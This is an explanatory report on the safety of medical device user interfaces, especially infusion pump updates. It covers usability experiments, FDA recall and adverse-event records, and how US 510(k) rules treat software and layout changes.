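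The second group was a harder test of the new design. Vicente reports in *Human Factors Engineering Can Improve Patient Safety* that these participants were professional nurses with an average of more than five years on the old design and half an hour on the new one. They made concentration errors on the old design and none on the new one. Vicente concludes that negligence and incompetence cannot be the cause, because changing the device would then have made no difference. The experiment shows that the design matters, but it cannot rule out other causes, since a better screen can also compensate for poor training or a rushed nurse.

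Vicente argued the case in *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety*, in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2000). The newsletter also carried a reply, written at Abbott's request, by another specialist in human-machine interfaces. He agreed with most of Vicente's premises about how people use machines, but called the logic of the proposed fix flawed and said it lacked a true systems approach. Although he had a commercial sponsor, his complaint about systems has some merit, because a simulated pump leaves out the drug cupboard, the prescription and the colleague who checks the settings.

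Later experiments also favour redesigned pumps, though the evidence is less certain for errors than for speed and effort. *Improved usability of a multi-infusion setup using a centralized control interface* (Doesburg, Cnossen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 18 intensive care nurses in a mock unit. One group controlled several pumps from a single new screen, and the other used the separate pumps they knew. Nurses made about one error each with the new screen and three with the familiar pumps, and the new screen took 40 key presses against 73. The groups took about the same time.

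In another trial, described in *Combining situated Cognitive Engineering with a novel testing method*, Schnittker, Schmettow and colleagues (2016) had 25 nurses do eight critical tasks three times on a new pump interface and on a reference one. With the new interface, the nurses made 18% fewer errors, their task times were 42% shorter and their mental effort was 39% lower. *The effectiveness and efficiency of a new infusion pump interface*, a University of Twente thesis, describes a very similar comparison with 25 people, possibly the same trial. It also reports less time and effort on the new design, but generally no difference in the number of errors. If both describe the same trial, whether the new interface was safer depends on how one counts the errors.

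### When people already know another layout

The nurses in the Toronto and Groningen experiments did better on an interface they had barely used than on one they had used for years. This suggests that a better layout can overcome old habits quickly. But the new designs looked very different from the old ones, and most updates don't change an interface's appearance that much.

Psychologists call it *negative transfer* when an old habit causes errors in a new setting. Besnard and Cacitti (2005) studied it in *Interface changes causing accidents* after a fatal steelworks accident in which they suspected that an operator had treated a changed machine like the old one. They reproduced the suspected error in an experiment and found that errors were more likely when the changed interface did nothing to inhibit the old way of working. They argue that the danger comes from a new device that the operator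 wrongly takes to be familiar.

If this also holds for pumps, a modest update can be riskier for experienced staff than a complete redesign. Nurses have to read the screens when a redesign replaces 27 of them with 12 unfamiliar ones, but if an update only swaps "confirm" and "cancel" on a screen they know, they will probably press where "confirm" used to be. This is an inference from a steelworks, and the pump experiments above did not test it, but it agrees with FDA's warning about dials that turn the opposite way from the ones users know.

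*Using simulation to explore the impact of device design* (2019) most clearly separates the effect of design from the effect of habit. It tested a much simpler device, the plastic tube that clinicians insert into a vein for a drip. Learners trained on one of two designs until they were fluent, which took a mean of 10.2 attempts in both groups, so neither design was harder to learn. Switching to the other design then significantly reduced their performance. According to the paper, errors after such a switch may raise the risk of complications and infection.

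Switching between interfaces can also weaken skills people already have. In *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, Raissi, Dimara and colleagues had people alternate between two abstract keyboard layouts. Even small differences in the second layout significantly reduced performance across the whole of the first. Nurses who move between wards are in a similar position if their hospital updates its pumps one ward at a time, though a pump's screen is not a keyboard and the nurses would have had far more practice on the old version than the participants had on the first layout.

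*Protocol for Usability Testing and Validation of the ISO Draft International Standard* (2017) describes a planned experiment closer to clinical practice. Sixty respiratory therapists and students would work on one model of ventilator and then, after a very short training session, on another. Half would see each manufacturer's own terms on the screens, and half would see a common vocabulary from a draft international standard. The comparison would show whether shared terms make switching ventilators safer. It would not show whether switching is less safe than staying on one model, because every participant would switch.

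In *Medication Safety Amid Technological Change*, Reale, Ariosto and colleagues (2023) tested staff nurses at Vanderbilt before the hospital switched barcode systems for giving medicines. They note that nobody had established standards for keeping such a transition safe.

In the experiment most relevant to interface rules, experienced nurses would program a pump they use every day, half of them with the current software and half with the update. Researchers would count errors on the first day and again some weeks later. None of the experiments above does this. The closest ones compare a new prototype with a familiar product, use novices, or use a different kind of device. The claim that habit makes updates dangerous and the claim that good design quickly removes the danger therefore both rest on analogy.

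Users may also resist a safer design for reasons unrelated to its error rate, so complaints after an update are poor evidence that it made the device more dangerous. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns observe that staff who know one brand of device will find a different interface awkward even if it is safer. *The cognitive costs of upgrades*, a review of studies of ordinary software, traces users' dislike of new versions to several causes, including negative transfer, and warns that people who put off upgrades can be left with security holes.

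### Errors too rare for a laboratory to count

Recent studies mostly test devices as they are sold. In *Usability, workload, and error rates across four IV smart pumps*, 31 nursing students wearing eye-tracking glasses programmed the same infusion on pumps from four makers, and the workload they reported differed significantly between pumps. Students are useful for comparing designs because they bring few habits to the task, but they cannot show how an update affects people who are used to the old interface. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experienced nurses do 12 tasks in a mock intensive care unit. They tested only one pump, so their study is closer to the tests that makers run for regulators.

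Simulation can make performance look worse or better than it would be in practice. Participants may take less care because they know that no patient will suffer, but they also work without interruptions. *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the usability of transport ventilators* (2026) used a calm room to isolate problems with the machines. It predicts slower work and more failures in real transport, where the operator must watch the patient, manage drugs and do without immediate help. It also suggests that some participants' earlier experience with one manufacturer's equipment may have influenced the results. These distortions matter less when researchers compare two designs under the same conditions than when they estimate how often errors happen on a ward.

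Experiments that give participants ten practice numbers or half an hour of training cannot show how people perform after a year, when they have stopped reading the prompts. In the 2011 experiment, speed did not change significantly over the 100 entries, but those entries took only a few minutes on the keypad.

The hardest limit to overcome is that errors are rare. In the 2013 experiment, 33 people each entered 20 numbers with the arrow keys and confirmed no wrong ones. Even if all 660 entries were independent, that result is compatible with a true error rate as high as one in 220. If nurses got one number in a thousand wrong on the current screen and an update halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 entries on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance. At 20 entries a person, that is about 2,350 people for each screen.

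Deaths are rarer still. Thimbleby and Cairns cite an estimate that programming errors on one model of painkiller pump killed between one patient in 33,000 and one in 338,800. No laboratory experiment could detect a change in a rate that low. Experimenters instead count the slips that might lead to harm, and they often use planted faults or time pressure to make those slips more frequent. These experiments can identify the worse of two designs when the difference is large, as it was for missing decimal points, but they have little power to show that a small change to a screen is harmless.

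## What recall and incident records show

Laboratory studies cannot count rare errors, but hospitals use medical devices on millions of patients, and US manufacturers must report many of the things that go wrong. FDA publishes these reports in two databases, one for recalls and another, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), for deaths, injuries and malfunctions that people have linked to a device.

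### How a fault gets into the records

In a recall, a maker or distributor corrects or removes a device that violates the law or may hurt patients. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, though FDA can order one. The device often stays in use, and the maker sends a warning letter, new instructions or a software update instead of taking it back.

FDA then assigns the recall to a class. Class I means a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, Class II means temporary or reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers devices that break the rules but probably won't hurt anyone. The record gives the maker's reason for the recall, and FDA may add its own finding of the cause. In FDA's record of a 2021 recall, Philips reports that one of its ultrasound systems could freeze if the user pressed other buttons before a screen capture had finished. FDA gives the cause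 as "software design". It could give the same cause for an arithmetic fault unrelated to the buttons, so this field does not show whether the interface played a part.

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes are legally required to report certain adverse events. Anyone else may report voluntarily. FDA requires hospitals to report a death associated with a device to both the agency and the manufacturer. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, and to FDA only if they do not know who made the device. Reporting near misses is voluntary, so if a nurse programs ten times the right dose and notices in time, the error will appear in federal records only if someone chooses to report it.

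### Defects that arrived with an update

In *General Principles of Software Validation*, FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the maker had introduced the defect by changing the software after the device first went on sale.

This figure is the most direct statistical support for regulating updates, because a system that examined only the first version of each device could not have caught the defects behind four in five of these software recalls. But FDA used the figure to argue for software validation, the maker's own duty to test and document its work. FDA did not say whether it had reviewed any of the 192 changes before release, so the figure is not evidence that review would have stopped them. FDA also did not say how many of the changes affected a screen or an alarm.

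The figure is also old, since the most recent recall in it dates from 1998. The regulation that made software validation compulsory, now FDA's main rule for preventing such defects, took effect on June 1, 1997, so most of the recalls predate it. Makers may do better today because of the regulation, or worse because they update devices more often.

FDA's finding that updates accounted for 79% of software recalls does not show that an update is riskier than an original release, because a device can have many updates. If a typical device had one original version and four updates, and each of the five was equally likely to contain a defect bad enough for a recall, updates would account for 80% of software recalls. If the typical device had ten updates, the 79% figure would mean that each update was less than half as risky as the original. FDA did not publish the number of updates, so nobody can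 say which of these is closer to the truth.

### Later counts

The most detailed later study is *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, by Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013). They merged 13,413 recall records from 2006 to 2011 into 5,294 recalls by combining those that gave the same reason, since one fault can produce a separate record for every model it affects. They then searched the stated reasons for 461 computer-related words, read the 4,200 matches by hand, and added some cases the search had missed.

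Alemzadeh and colleagues identified 1,210 computer-related recalls, 22.9% of all the recalls they studied. Software was at fault in 778 of these, or 14.7% of the total. The others came from hardware, batteries, sensors and similar parts, or from causes recorded too vaguely to sort. They also grouped the recalls by what went wrong for the user or patient.

| What went wrong | Recalls | In Class I | Share in Class I |
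|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or output | 335 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Device would not operate | 269 | 12 | 4.5% |
| Display or image error | 168 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Treatment stopped or failed | 150 | 18 | 12.0% |
| Physical hazard, such as shock or overdose | 91 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Alarm or message error | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |

Alarm, message, display and image errors together account for 252 recalls, about a fifth of the total. FDA put only five of them in Class I. A recall for interrupted treatment was about twenty times as likely to be put in Class I as one for a display error. This suggests that not every display fault is as serious as a stopped pump, but the class depends on FDA's judgement of the chance of harm, which is hard to estimate for software.

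Most of the 252 recalls were for malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted only recalls in which some part of the device had failed, such as its software, hardware or battery. A pump that leaves a nurse guessing whether to enter pounds or kilograms has not failed in that sense, so the study provides little evidence about layouts that mislead people while working as the maker intended.

In 623 of the 778 software recalls, the manufacturer's remedy was a new version or a patch. These updates can introduce new defects, as Baxter's alarm repair did.

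The newest counts come from Sedgwick's *Product Safety and Recall Index* (2026), a quarterly report based on federal data. The index counted 1,059 device recalls in 2024, a four-year high, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The number fell by about 8% in 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Sedgwick* (2026). Software caused 31 of 236 recalls in the first quarter of 2025 and 44 of 251 in the second, when it was the leading cause, 24x7 reports. In the first quarter of 2026, software caused 24 of 219 recalls, while device failure caused 41. Software's share in these quarters ranged from 11% to 18%, close to the 14.7% that Alemzadeh and colleagues found for 2006 to 2011.

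Anne Reid, an FDA official, told a 2026 conference that Class I recalls, the most serious kind, rose by 232% between 2020 and 2025. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that she disliked the numbers but that the agency was glad companies were identifying and reporting problems themselves. More candid reporting and a larger number of devices in use could each explain part of the rise.

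Comparisons over time are shaky because analysts sort recalls differently. According to FDA data reported by FDAnews, software caused 24% of device recalls in 2011. That would be about 285 of the roughly 1,190 recalls that Alemzadeh and colleagues counted for that year. Yet an analysis cited by MedTech Intelligence found only 627 software-related recalls from 2011 to 2015, or about 125 a year. Sedgwick's list of leading causes, which includes device failure, software and mislabelling, does not separate faults introduced by an update from faults in the original product. The 1992 to 1998 figure is still the one to cite for that breakdown.

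### The 2010 review of infusion pumps

FDA examined infusion pumps more closely than most devices. Its *White Paper* (2010) covers about 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009. FDA classified 14 of the recalls as Class I and 70 as Class II. The reports included 710 deaths, according to *Infusing Patients Safely* (AAMI 2010), an account of a conference that FDA held in October 2010 with the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). They also included more than 19,000 serious injuries, according to HCPLive, a medical news site.

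FDA named software defects, user interface issues, and mechanical or electrical failures as the most common types of problem in these reports. It did not rank them or publish the share of reports that involved software or the interface.

The white paper distinguishes two kinds of fault that can look identical to a nurse. On one pump, a software defect called "key bounce" sometimes registered one press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100. FDA lists this under software because the pump did not do what its maker intended. It lists the pounds-or-kilograms screen under the user interface because that pump accepts exactly what the nurse types.

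A fault is in the design if the interface would still mislead people when the software did exactly what its specification required. Otherwise it is in the code, even if the only sign of it is a wrong number on a screen. Engineers can find coding faults by checking the software against its specification, but they are unlikely to find design faults that way because the software passes. To find those, somebody has to watch users try the software.

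### Three faults in 2026 in functions that look secondary

Dose entry and alarms are obviously dangerous things to get wrong. Three notices from autumn 2026 concern functions that look more like administration.

Philips makes the Lumify, an ultrasound probe that plugs into a phone or tablet and that users register through an app. Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026), which carries the agency's information, describes a software fault that can make the app fail to recognise a registered probe. The app then asks for registration again, without warning, and will not scan until the user completes it. Registration needs Wi-Fi or a mobile signal, which ambulance and aircraft crews may not have. Philips has received reports that the prompt stopped these crews from scanning and delayed care. Recall Atlas' *Philips Ultrasound, LLC recalls Philips Lumify Diagnostic Ultrasound System* (2026),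 copied from FDA's recall database, lists the recall as Class I.

As of September 29, Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths associated with the problem. The evidence that scans were delayed is stronger than the evidence that the delays caused this harm. The alert doesn't separate injuries and deaths linked to the registration prompt from those linked to a second fault, an unstable cable connection that can interrupt a scan. Patients who need an ultrasound scan in a helicopter are also often close to death already, so to blame the prompt for a death, an investigator would have to know what the scan would have shown and whether the crew could have acted on it in time.

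The Lumify case involves both kinds of fault. A coding error makes the app forget the registration, but Philips also made the design decision to require registration for scanning and a network connection for registration. A tester with good Wi-Fi would have seen a mildly annoying extra screen, but with the phone in flight mode the same tester would have found that the probe did not work.

The second notice concerns a hospital glucose meter. The company announcement in FDA's *Nova Biomedical® Announces Global Medical Device Correction for StatStrip® Glucose Hospital Meter* (2026) describes how the previous patient's details may stay on the screen after a nurse scans the next patient's barcode. If the nurse accepts those details, the meter files the new result in the wrong patient's record, even if the measurement is accurate. Someone may then give insulin to a patient who does not need it,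 or fail to treat one who does. Nova started the correction on July 24, 2026 and announced it on October 5.

This coding fault does harm only if the nurse misses it. The confirmation step is there so that she can catch a wrong name, but she has probably pressed "accept" thousands of times when the name was right. Nova would have learned little about this problem from a usability test with correct software. Experimenters could have measured how much protection the step gives by deliberately leaving the wrong name on the screen.

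The third notice is about a BPAP device, a breathing machine that pushes air through a mask at one pressure when the patient breathes in and a lower one when the patient breathes out. FDA's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026) carries a notice from its supplier, React Health, that the machine may report incorrect pressure statistics when Targeted VT is on, a setting that aims for a set volume of air in each breath. The fault React Health describes is in the treatment record, which cannot hurt anyone directly, but a clinician who adjusts the machine from those figures could raise or lower the pressure unnecessarily.

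A change to any of these functions could easily seem minor, because a developer who altered the registration screen or the statistics page would not be touching the scan or the airflow. But all three notices mainly describe faults in code, so they are stronger evidence for thorough software testing than for making officials examine screen layouts. It is also unclear from the notices whether an update introduced the fault or whether it was there from the start.

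### What the records leave out

Estimating the risk of interface updates requires both the number that caused harm and the number released, but nobody publishes the number released. Makers document some changes only in their own files, so the public record contains the updates that went wrong and few of those that went well. The 192 bad software changes from 1992 to 1998 would be about one in ten if makers released 2,000 changes in those years and about one in a thousand if they released 200,000, and these rates would justify very different rules.

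FDA cites a market estimate of more than two million external pumps in US hospitals and other healthcare settings in 2006, which works out at roughly one adverse event report a year for every 180 pumps. But the reports also cover pumps in patients' homes, which the estimate leaves out. Nobody counted the infusions either, so the rate doesn't account for how much each pump was used, which may vary widely.

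The count of harmful updates is too low by an unknown amount. In 2010 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, said that the figure of about 700 pump deaths could be a "gross underestimate", because most such deaths may not be reported to the agency as device malfunctions (Simmons 2010, HealthLeaders Media). Counts also depend on how willing staff are to report incidents. According to AAMI's conference report, the US Veterans Health Administration set up a safety centre in 1999 and stopped punishing staff who reported incidents, and its reports of close calls rose 900-fold. Most of that rise almost certainly came from staff reporting a larger share of close calls.

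Recall records are also incomplete because companies do not always report their recalls promptly, or at all. FDA's *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)* (2026) concerns a sister model of the Luna breathing machine. BMC, the Chinese manufacturer, replaced defective software on 20,160 machines in the United States without telling customers, and reported the recall to FDA only afterward, in July 2026. Until BMC reported it, the database was missing a recall that FDA placed in Class I, its most serious category. MedTech Dive reports that Philips warned customers in 2022 about a voltage problem in its ultrasound equipment and fixed the software defect, but never reported this to FDA, which raised the omission in a 2025 letter to the company.

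The label "user error" causes the worst distortion for interface design. The Edmonton pump delivered what the nurses had programmed, so a hospital could truthfully have reported that the device worked and the nurse made a mistake. A hospital may also blame a nurse who accepts the wrong name on a glucose meter, at least until the maker announces a fault. Once a hospital has filed an event as user error, people have little reason to look at the screen. Manufacturers' reports can also obscure design problems. FDA notes in its 2014 pump guidance that makers described some problems as "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these to designs they could have corrected.

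Pat Baird, an engineer at the pump maker Baxter, read more than 1,000 MAUDE reports on pumps from 2007 to 2009 for the AAMI conference. The reports sometimes left basic questions unanswered, even for the most serious incidents, and those about deaths contained much less detail than those about injuries. FDA cautioned that his conclusions might not be sound because the data were incomplete. Baird agreed that broad labels such as "misprogramming" and "use error" were of little use, since the industry already knew these problems were common. But by reading the reports one at a time, he found a more specific pattern in which nurses typed the right number into the wrong field. A maker can use that finding to check whether two fields on its new screen are easy to confuse, even without knowing how often the error happens.

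## Which interface changes US rules send back to the regulator

Suppose the maker of an infusion pump learns that nurses type the right number into the wrong field, as Baird found, and redesigns the screen to separate the two fields. The maker must review, test and record the change like any other, and decide whether to file a new 510(k). At first the maker uses its own judgement to decide this, based on one phrase in the federal regulations and how FDA interprets it.

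### What every change requires

A maker that changes a screen has much the same duties after the February 2026 switch to ISO 13485 as before, because the old and new requirements are "substantially similar" as a whole, according to FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). Many companies' procedures still cite section 820.30(i) for design changes. That section is now blank and clause 7.3.9 of the standard governs design changes, according to the *Definitive Guide to Change Management & Change Control for Medical Devices* by Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software.

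Under this clause the maker needs a written procedure for changes. It must also judge how much each change matters for the device's function, performance, usability and safety, according to a checklist for manufacturers from ComplianceQuest, another software vendor. Because usability is on the list, a maker can't approve a new layout merely because the pump still delivers the right dose. The maker must then verify the change, that is, check that the device meets its specification. Where appropriate, it must also validate the change, that is, check that the device meets its users' needs. Validation covers faults in the design, such as the pounds-or-kilograms screen.

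The current rules, in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), apply these design requirements to every class II and class III device and to any class I device that runs on software, so they cover nearly every device with a programmable screen. Class III devices are the riskiest, the reverse of the order for recalls. If a maker ignores the requirements, its device is legally "adulterated", and FDA can act against the device and the people responsible even if the device has never hurt anyone. Congress gave FDA this power over design in 1990, after finding that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls.

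Even a "tweak" counts as a design change, but the maker can keep the paperwork in proportion to the change. FDA's 2017 guidance on non-software changes includes two model records. The record for a label with a new company name, logo and layout skips the checklist and explains in a paragraph why none of this could affect how anyone uses the device. The record for a heart-surgery tube whose guidewire loses its coating answers FDA's questions one by one and refers to the risk assessment and test results. Whatever the change, the maker must give reasons that an outside reader can follow, not just tick "yes" or "no".

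FDA normally sees these records only when it inspects the company. FDA explains in its Q&A page, *Quality Management System Regulation*, that inspectors may now also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rules kept from them. Greenlight Guru's *FDA inspections under QMSR* lists change control, including software changes, as one of six areas in the new inspection manual. An FDA compliance official said that investigators "often see problems arise when change occurs", according to Medtech Insight's *Review Risks When Making Product Or Process Changes, FDA Official Warns*. But FDA schedules inspections by risk, so an inspector may not read the record of a changed screen until years after hospitals began using it, if at all.

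### The legal test

Under a binding rule, section 807.81(a)(3) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a maker must file a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. The main exception is a change that FDA has already authorised in a predetermined change control plan. The same section, which appears in LegalFix's *When a premarket notification submission is required*, requires the maker to file at least 90 days before it plans to start selling.

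The word "could" makes the test easier to meet, since it covers effects that might never happen. "Significantly" makes it harder to meet, but the regulation gives no scale for measuring significance. The effect can be good or bad, so a change that makes a device much safer also meets the test.

FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret this wording differently. It published its first guidance on the question in 1997, withdrew a 2011 draft replacement, and in October 2017 issued the two guidances now in use, one for software changes and one for other changes. Neither is binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law, and "should" in the guidance means only that FDA recommends something. In practice, a manufacturer that departs from the guidance has to persuade FDA that its own reading of the regulation is right.

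### Four questions about a software change

The maker first asks whether it intends the change to significantly improve safety or effectiveness. If so, FDA expects a new 510(k). Otherwise, the maker works through four more questions in order until an answer determines whether a new 510(k) is needed.

The maker first asks whether the change only strengthens security. If so, it records the change in its own files instead of making a new submission to FDA. In FDA's example, a maker adds encryption, a passcode for remote users and a timeout. The passcode and timeout are part of the user interface, and an extra step before use can delay care, as the Lumify recall illustrates. The maker can keep this change on file only because its analysis found no other effect on the device.

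Next the maker checks whether the change only returns the device to the specification that FDA last cleared. If so, the maker analyses the effects of the repair and again records the change in its own files. In one example, a laboratory analyser cut off specimen numbers at an invalid character, so "12345%678" became "12345" and a result could be assigned to the wrong patient. The specification already defined how the software should handle such characters, but the software mishandled one of them. The repair needs no new submission to FDA, although the fault could have had serious consequences.

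Two examples show where this exemption ends. In both, an analyser wrongly merges new records about its chemicals with old ones. If the cause is a coding error, the maker documents the repair in its files. If the programmer followed a badly worded software requirement, the repair changes the specification, and the maker must go on to the next question.

Whether an interface change needs a new 510(k) depends roughly on whether it fixes a fault in the code or in the design. If Nova specified that its glucose meter should clear the previous patient's details, it could release a repair that does only that without a new 510(k). A pump maker that adds "kg" beside an ambiguous weight field is changing its specification, and FDA may also expect a filing because the change is intended to prevent wrong doses. Makers can therefore quickly repair a screen that breaks its specification, but often can't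 do the same for a screen that meets its specification and still misleads people.

The maker then checks whether the change creates or alters a hazard, or a cause of one, that could do serious harm and that the cleared device does not already control. If it does, the maker must file. The maker rates the severity of the harm before taking any protections into account. For example, a maker might add a measurement to the display of a device that monitors the brain's electrical activity. An error in the new calculation could lead to a misdiagnosis, and nothing in the cleared device guards against that error, so the maker must file.

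According to FDA, removing a measurement from the same kind of monitor raises no new risk, because a survey by the marketing department found that customers did not use the measurement. This reasoning is weak because FDA itself describes neurologists using that measurement, along with the raw trace, to reach a decision. A survey of customers may also miss the few doctors who rely on it.

The maker must also file if the change creates or alters a risk control that is necessary to prevent serious harm. It probably doesn't have to file if the change only improves a control that already worked or adds a redundant one. In two examples, a surgical robot halts when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. False halts distract surgeons, who have to press an override button to continue. A maker that reduces false halts by letting the instrument move further before stopping must file,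 even though it has analyzed the new limit and found it safe. If it instead calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the old limit, this question does not require a filing.

The last question is whether the change could significantly affect the device's clinical function or performance. A laboratory analyser needs a new 510(k) if it runs 20% faster by giving the chemical reaction less time, since the results could change. It doesn't need one if it runs 5% faster by moving samples sooner.

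Makers also have to consider changes that nobody can see on the screen. If programmers completely rewrite a patient monitor's alarm logic, the maker may have to file with the regulator even if the monitor looks the same and its performance claims haven't changed. Makers also need to carefully assess a move to a new operating system.

### FDA's examples side by side

Six of FDA's examples concern what the user sees or does.

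| Change | Topic of the example | Outcome | FDA's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New company logo behind every screen | Cosmetic changes | Document to file | Does not affect clinical use |
| Larger type on a sterilizer's display | Clinical function | Document to file | Same information in the same places |
| Four images at once instead of two from a swallowed camera | Clinical function | Document to file | Image quality is unchanged |
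| Snooze button for a low-risk dialysis alarm | Clinical function | Document to file | Alarm goes off under the same conditions |
| One pump occlusion alarm becomes two | Risk controls | New 510(k) | Alarm protects against serious harm |
| Analyser blocks results with invalid specimen IDs, which operators used to check | Risk controls | New 510(k) | Lost or wrong results could cause serious harm |

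The two changes that need a filing alter something that keeps a known problem from causing serious injury. The other four leave such protections alone, at least as FDA describes them. The distinction does not depend on how much code changes, since the logo may affect far more code than the second occlusion message.

This does not fully explain the specimen ID example. FDA describes the operators' manual checks as adequate, and its general rule is that improving an adequate control probably needs no filing. It applies that rule to a hospital image archive that starts printing the patient's details on every page of a report, in addition to the existing identifiers. The difference is probably that the archive's change adds to the old protection, while the analyser's replaces it. If the new printing fails, staff can still match the pages by the old identifiers, but if the analyser misses an invalid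 ID, the operator may no longer be checking. The pump's two specific messages likewise replace the general one. FDA does not state this distinction as a rule, but it fits all three examples, so it would be sensible for a maker to check whether a change replaces an existing protection.

The same hazard can lead to different requirements. In two examples, invalid characters in specimen IDs could cause a result to go to the wrong patient. The maker that repairs its software to match the cleared specification documents the change, while the maker that automates the operator's check has to file with the regulator.

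Each example covers only one question, so none is a complete decision. FDA warns that an earlier question might already have led to a filing, and that real decisions depend on the details. The maker of the dialysis machine must settle whether the alarm protects against serious harm before it considers clinical function. The example assumes that the alarm does not. If the snooze button were on an alarm for blood leaking out of the circuit, the maker would probably have to file at the earlier question, about risk controls.

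The outcome for the sterilizer depends on the maker's motive, and no accident prompted the larger type. If staff had misread the temperature and used instruments that were not sterile, and the maker had made the same change to prevent a recurrence, FDA would probably expect a 510(k) because of the maker's intent.

The swallowed camera is the least convincing example. A doctor looks through thousands of pictures of the patient's gut, and the update shows four at a time instead of two. FDA's reason covers image quality and loading time, but not whether doctors spot as many lesions with four pictures on screen. A maker could test this by having doctors review recordings with known lesions in both formats.

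### Layouts, controls and workflow

FDA deals with interface changes more directly in its companion guidance, although that document formally excludes software changes. At step B5 of the flowcharts, FDA lists changes to how a device presents alarms or other information, the layout of its control panel, how it fits a hand or face, and the user's workflow. FDA warns that a new way of presenting information may affect how well people understand it, and that the effects of moving controls may vary with the situation.

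A manufacturer making such a change asks whether it significantly affects how people use the device, for example by adding less-trained users or by moving the device to places where noise could drown out an alarm. The manufacturer also asks whether a risk assessment finds new or significantly changed risks, whether validating the design requires clinical data, and whether testing reveals unexpected problems. If any answer is yes, the change probably needs a new 510(k).

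In one example, a maker adds a foot switch to an electrosurgical unit, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. Someone could step on the switch by accident and seriously injure the patient, so the maker must submit the change to the regulator. In another, the maker reshapes the grip of an ultrasound probe for comfort. A user might mishandle the probe, but the harm would be minor, so the maker only records the change in its own files. Changes made for comfort can still be risky, though. Moving the motor of a surgical handpiece closer to the surgeon's hand, for example, could cause burns.

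The two guidances treat uncertain risks differently. In the companion guidance, FDA tells makers not to dwell on hypothetical risks that lack scientific support, and a change is unlikely to need a filing if the likelihood of harm is negligible. Makers often cannot estimate that likelihood for software, so the software guidance uses severity alone. FDA says the threshold for filing is the same in both.

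The pump update that swaps "confirm" and "cancel" changes the layout, which step B5 covers directly. The four software questions do not mention layout, habit or workflow, so a maker using only those has to recognise for itself that an experienced nurse pressing the old position is a new cause of a wrong dose. A maker that thinks of software risk only as software failure could miss this, so it would do well to use the questions in step B5 even for a change made entirely in code.

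The companion guidance also gives makers an incentive to avoid new tests. If a design change calls for a new kind of test, or new criteria for passing, FDA considers a filing likely, unless the maker is updating its tests to keep up with science or standards. For example, if a maker's original tests never measured how experienced users cope with a new layout, deciding that the change requires such a test strengthens the case for a filing. Separately, FDA sorts devices into categories to determine what usability evidence the filing must contain.

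Labels and instructions are also part of the interface, and FDA treats adding a warning more leniently than removing one. A maker that warns laboratories that a newly approved drug may distort a test only has to document the change, but it must file with FDA if it deletes a warning about antibodies that do distort the test. Switching a device from prescription to over-the-counter sale also requires a filing, because untrained people may need quite different instructions.

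Adding a contraindication, a statement that certain patients should not use the device, normally requires a 510(k). But when the change is urgent for public health, FDA does not object if the maker changes the label, tells users quickly, and submits the new wording in a filing marked "change being effected". The software guidance has no equivalent exception for correcting a screen, though it refers makers repairing a recalled device to separate advice.

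### Rules that surprise makers

A maker must compare each change with the version that FDA last cleared, which may be many releases old. If five updates each move the "stop" key slightly, no single move matters much, but the key may end up where "start" used to be. Once the combined effect could significantly affect safety, the maker has to file a new 510(k). A maker that makes several changes at once must judge them separately and as a group. If one of them needs clearance, the maker can release the minor ones immediately as long as they work independently of it, but should describe them in the new 510(k) if the original would have covered those features.

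Comparing a change with the cleared version keeps the device close to the one that FDA reviewed. It does not measure how much nurses have to relearn, because their habits come from the latest release. If an update restored the cleared layout after five years of a different one, the comparison would show no difference, but nurses would face an unfamiliar screen. The maker would have to deal with that risk under its quality system.

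If the risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker must file with FDA even if the device passes every test. Test results can change the decision only when the maker had decided not to file and a result is unexpected. In one of FDA's examples, customers complain that a device heats fluid too slowly, so the maker fits a stronger heater. The risk of burns is now unacceptable before any safeguards are counted, so the maker must file however good the safeguards are.

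The rule requires a maker to file even when it has strong evidence of safety, because otherwise the maker would be the only judge of its riskiest changes. AECL showed the danger of that when it claimed to have made the Therac-25 far safer, shortly before more patients received overdoses. The maker's evidence still matters, since it goes into the filing.

The rule about intent may surprise makers most, since it covers improvements to safety. FDA enforced it in *ICU Medical* (2025), a warning letter dated April 4. ICU Medical had bought Smiths Medical, which made the Medfusion 4000 syringe pump and the CADD Solis VIP portable pump. FDA had last cleared the pumps in 2011 and 2013. The company later changed the pumps' software, partly to fix problems it had learned about from adverse event reports, and sent customers the new versions in response to a Class I recall involving false alarms and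 interrupted treatment.

During an inspection in summer 2024, FDA found ICU Medical's April 2023 assessment of the Medfusion update, which recorded new or significantly modified risks and a change to a risk control that protects against serious harm. ICU Medical's procedure called for a 510(k) in that situation, but the company had only documented the update in its own files. It had also added a statement to the labelling that FDA had not reviewed the software, which FDA said was not enough. The Minnesota Star Tribune (2025) reported that ICU Medical was working to fix the problem.

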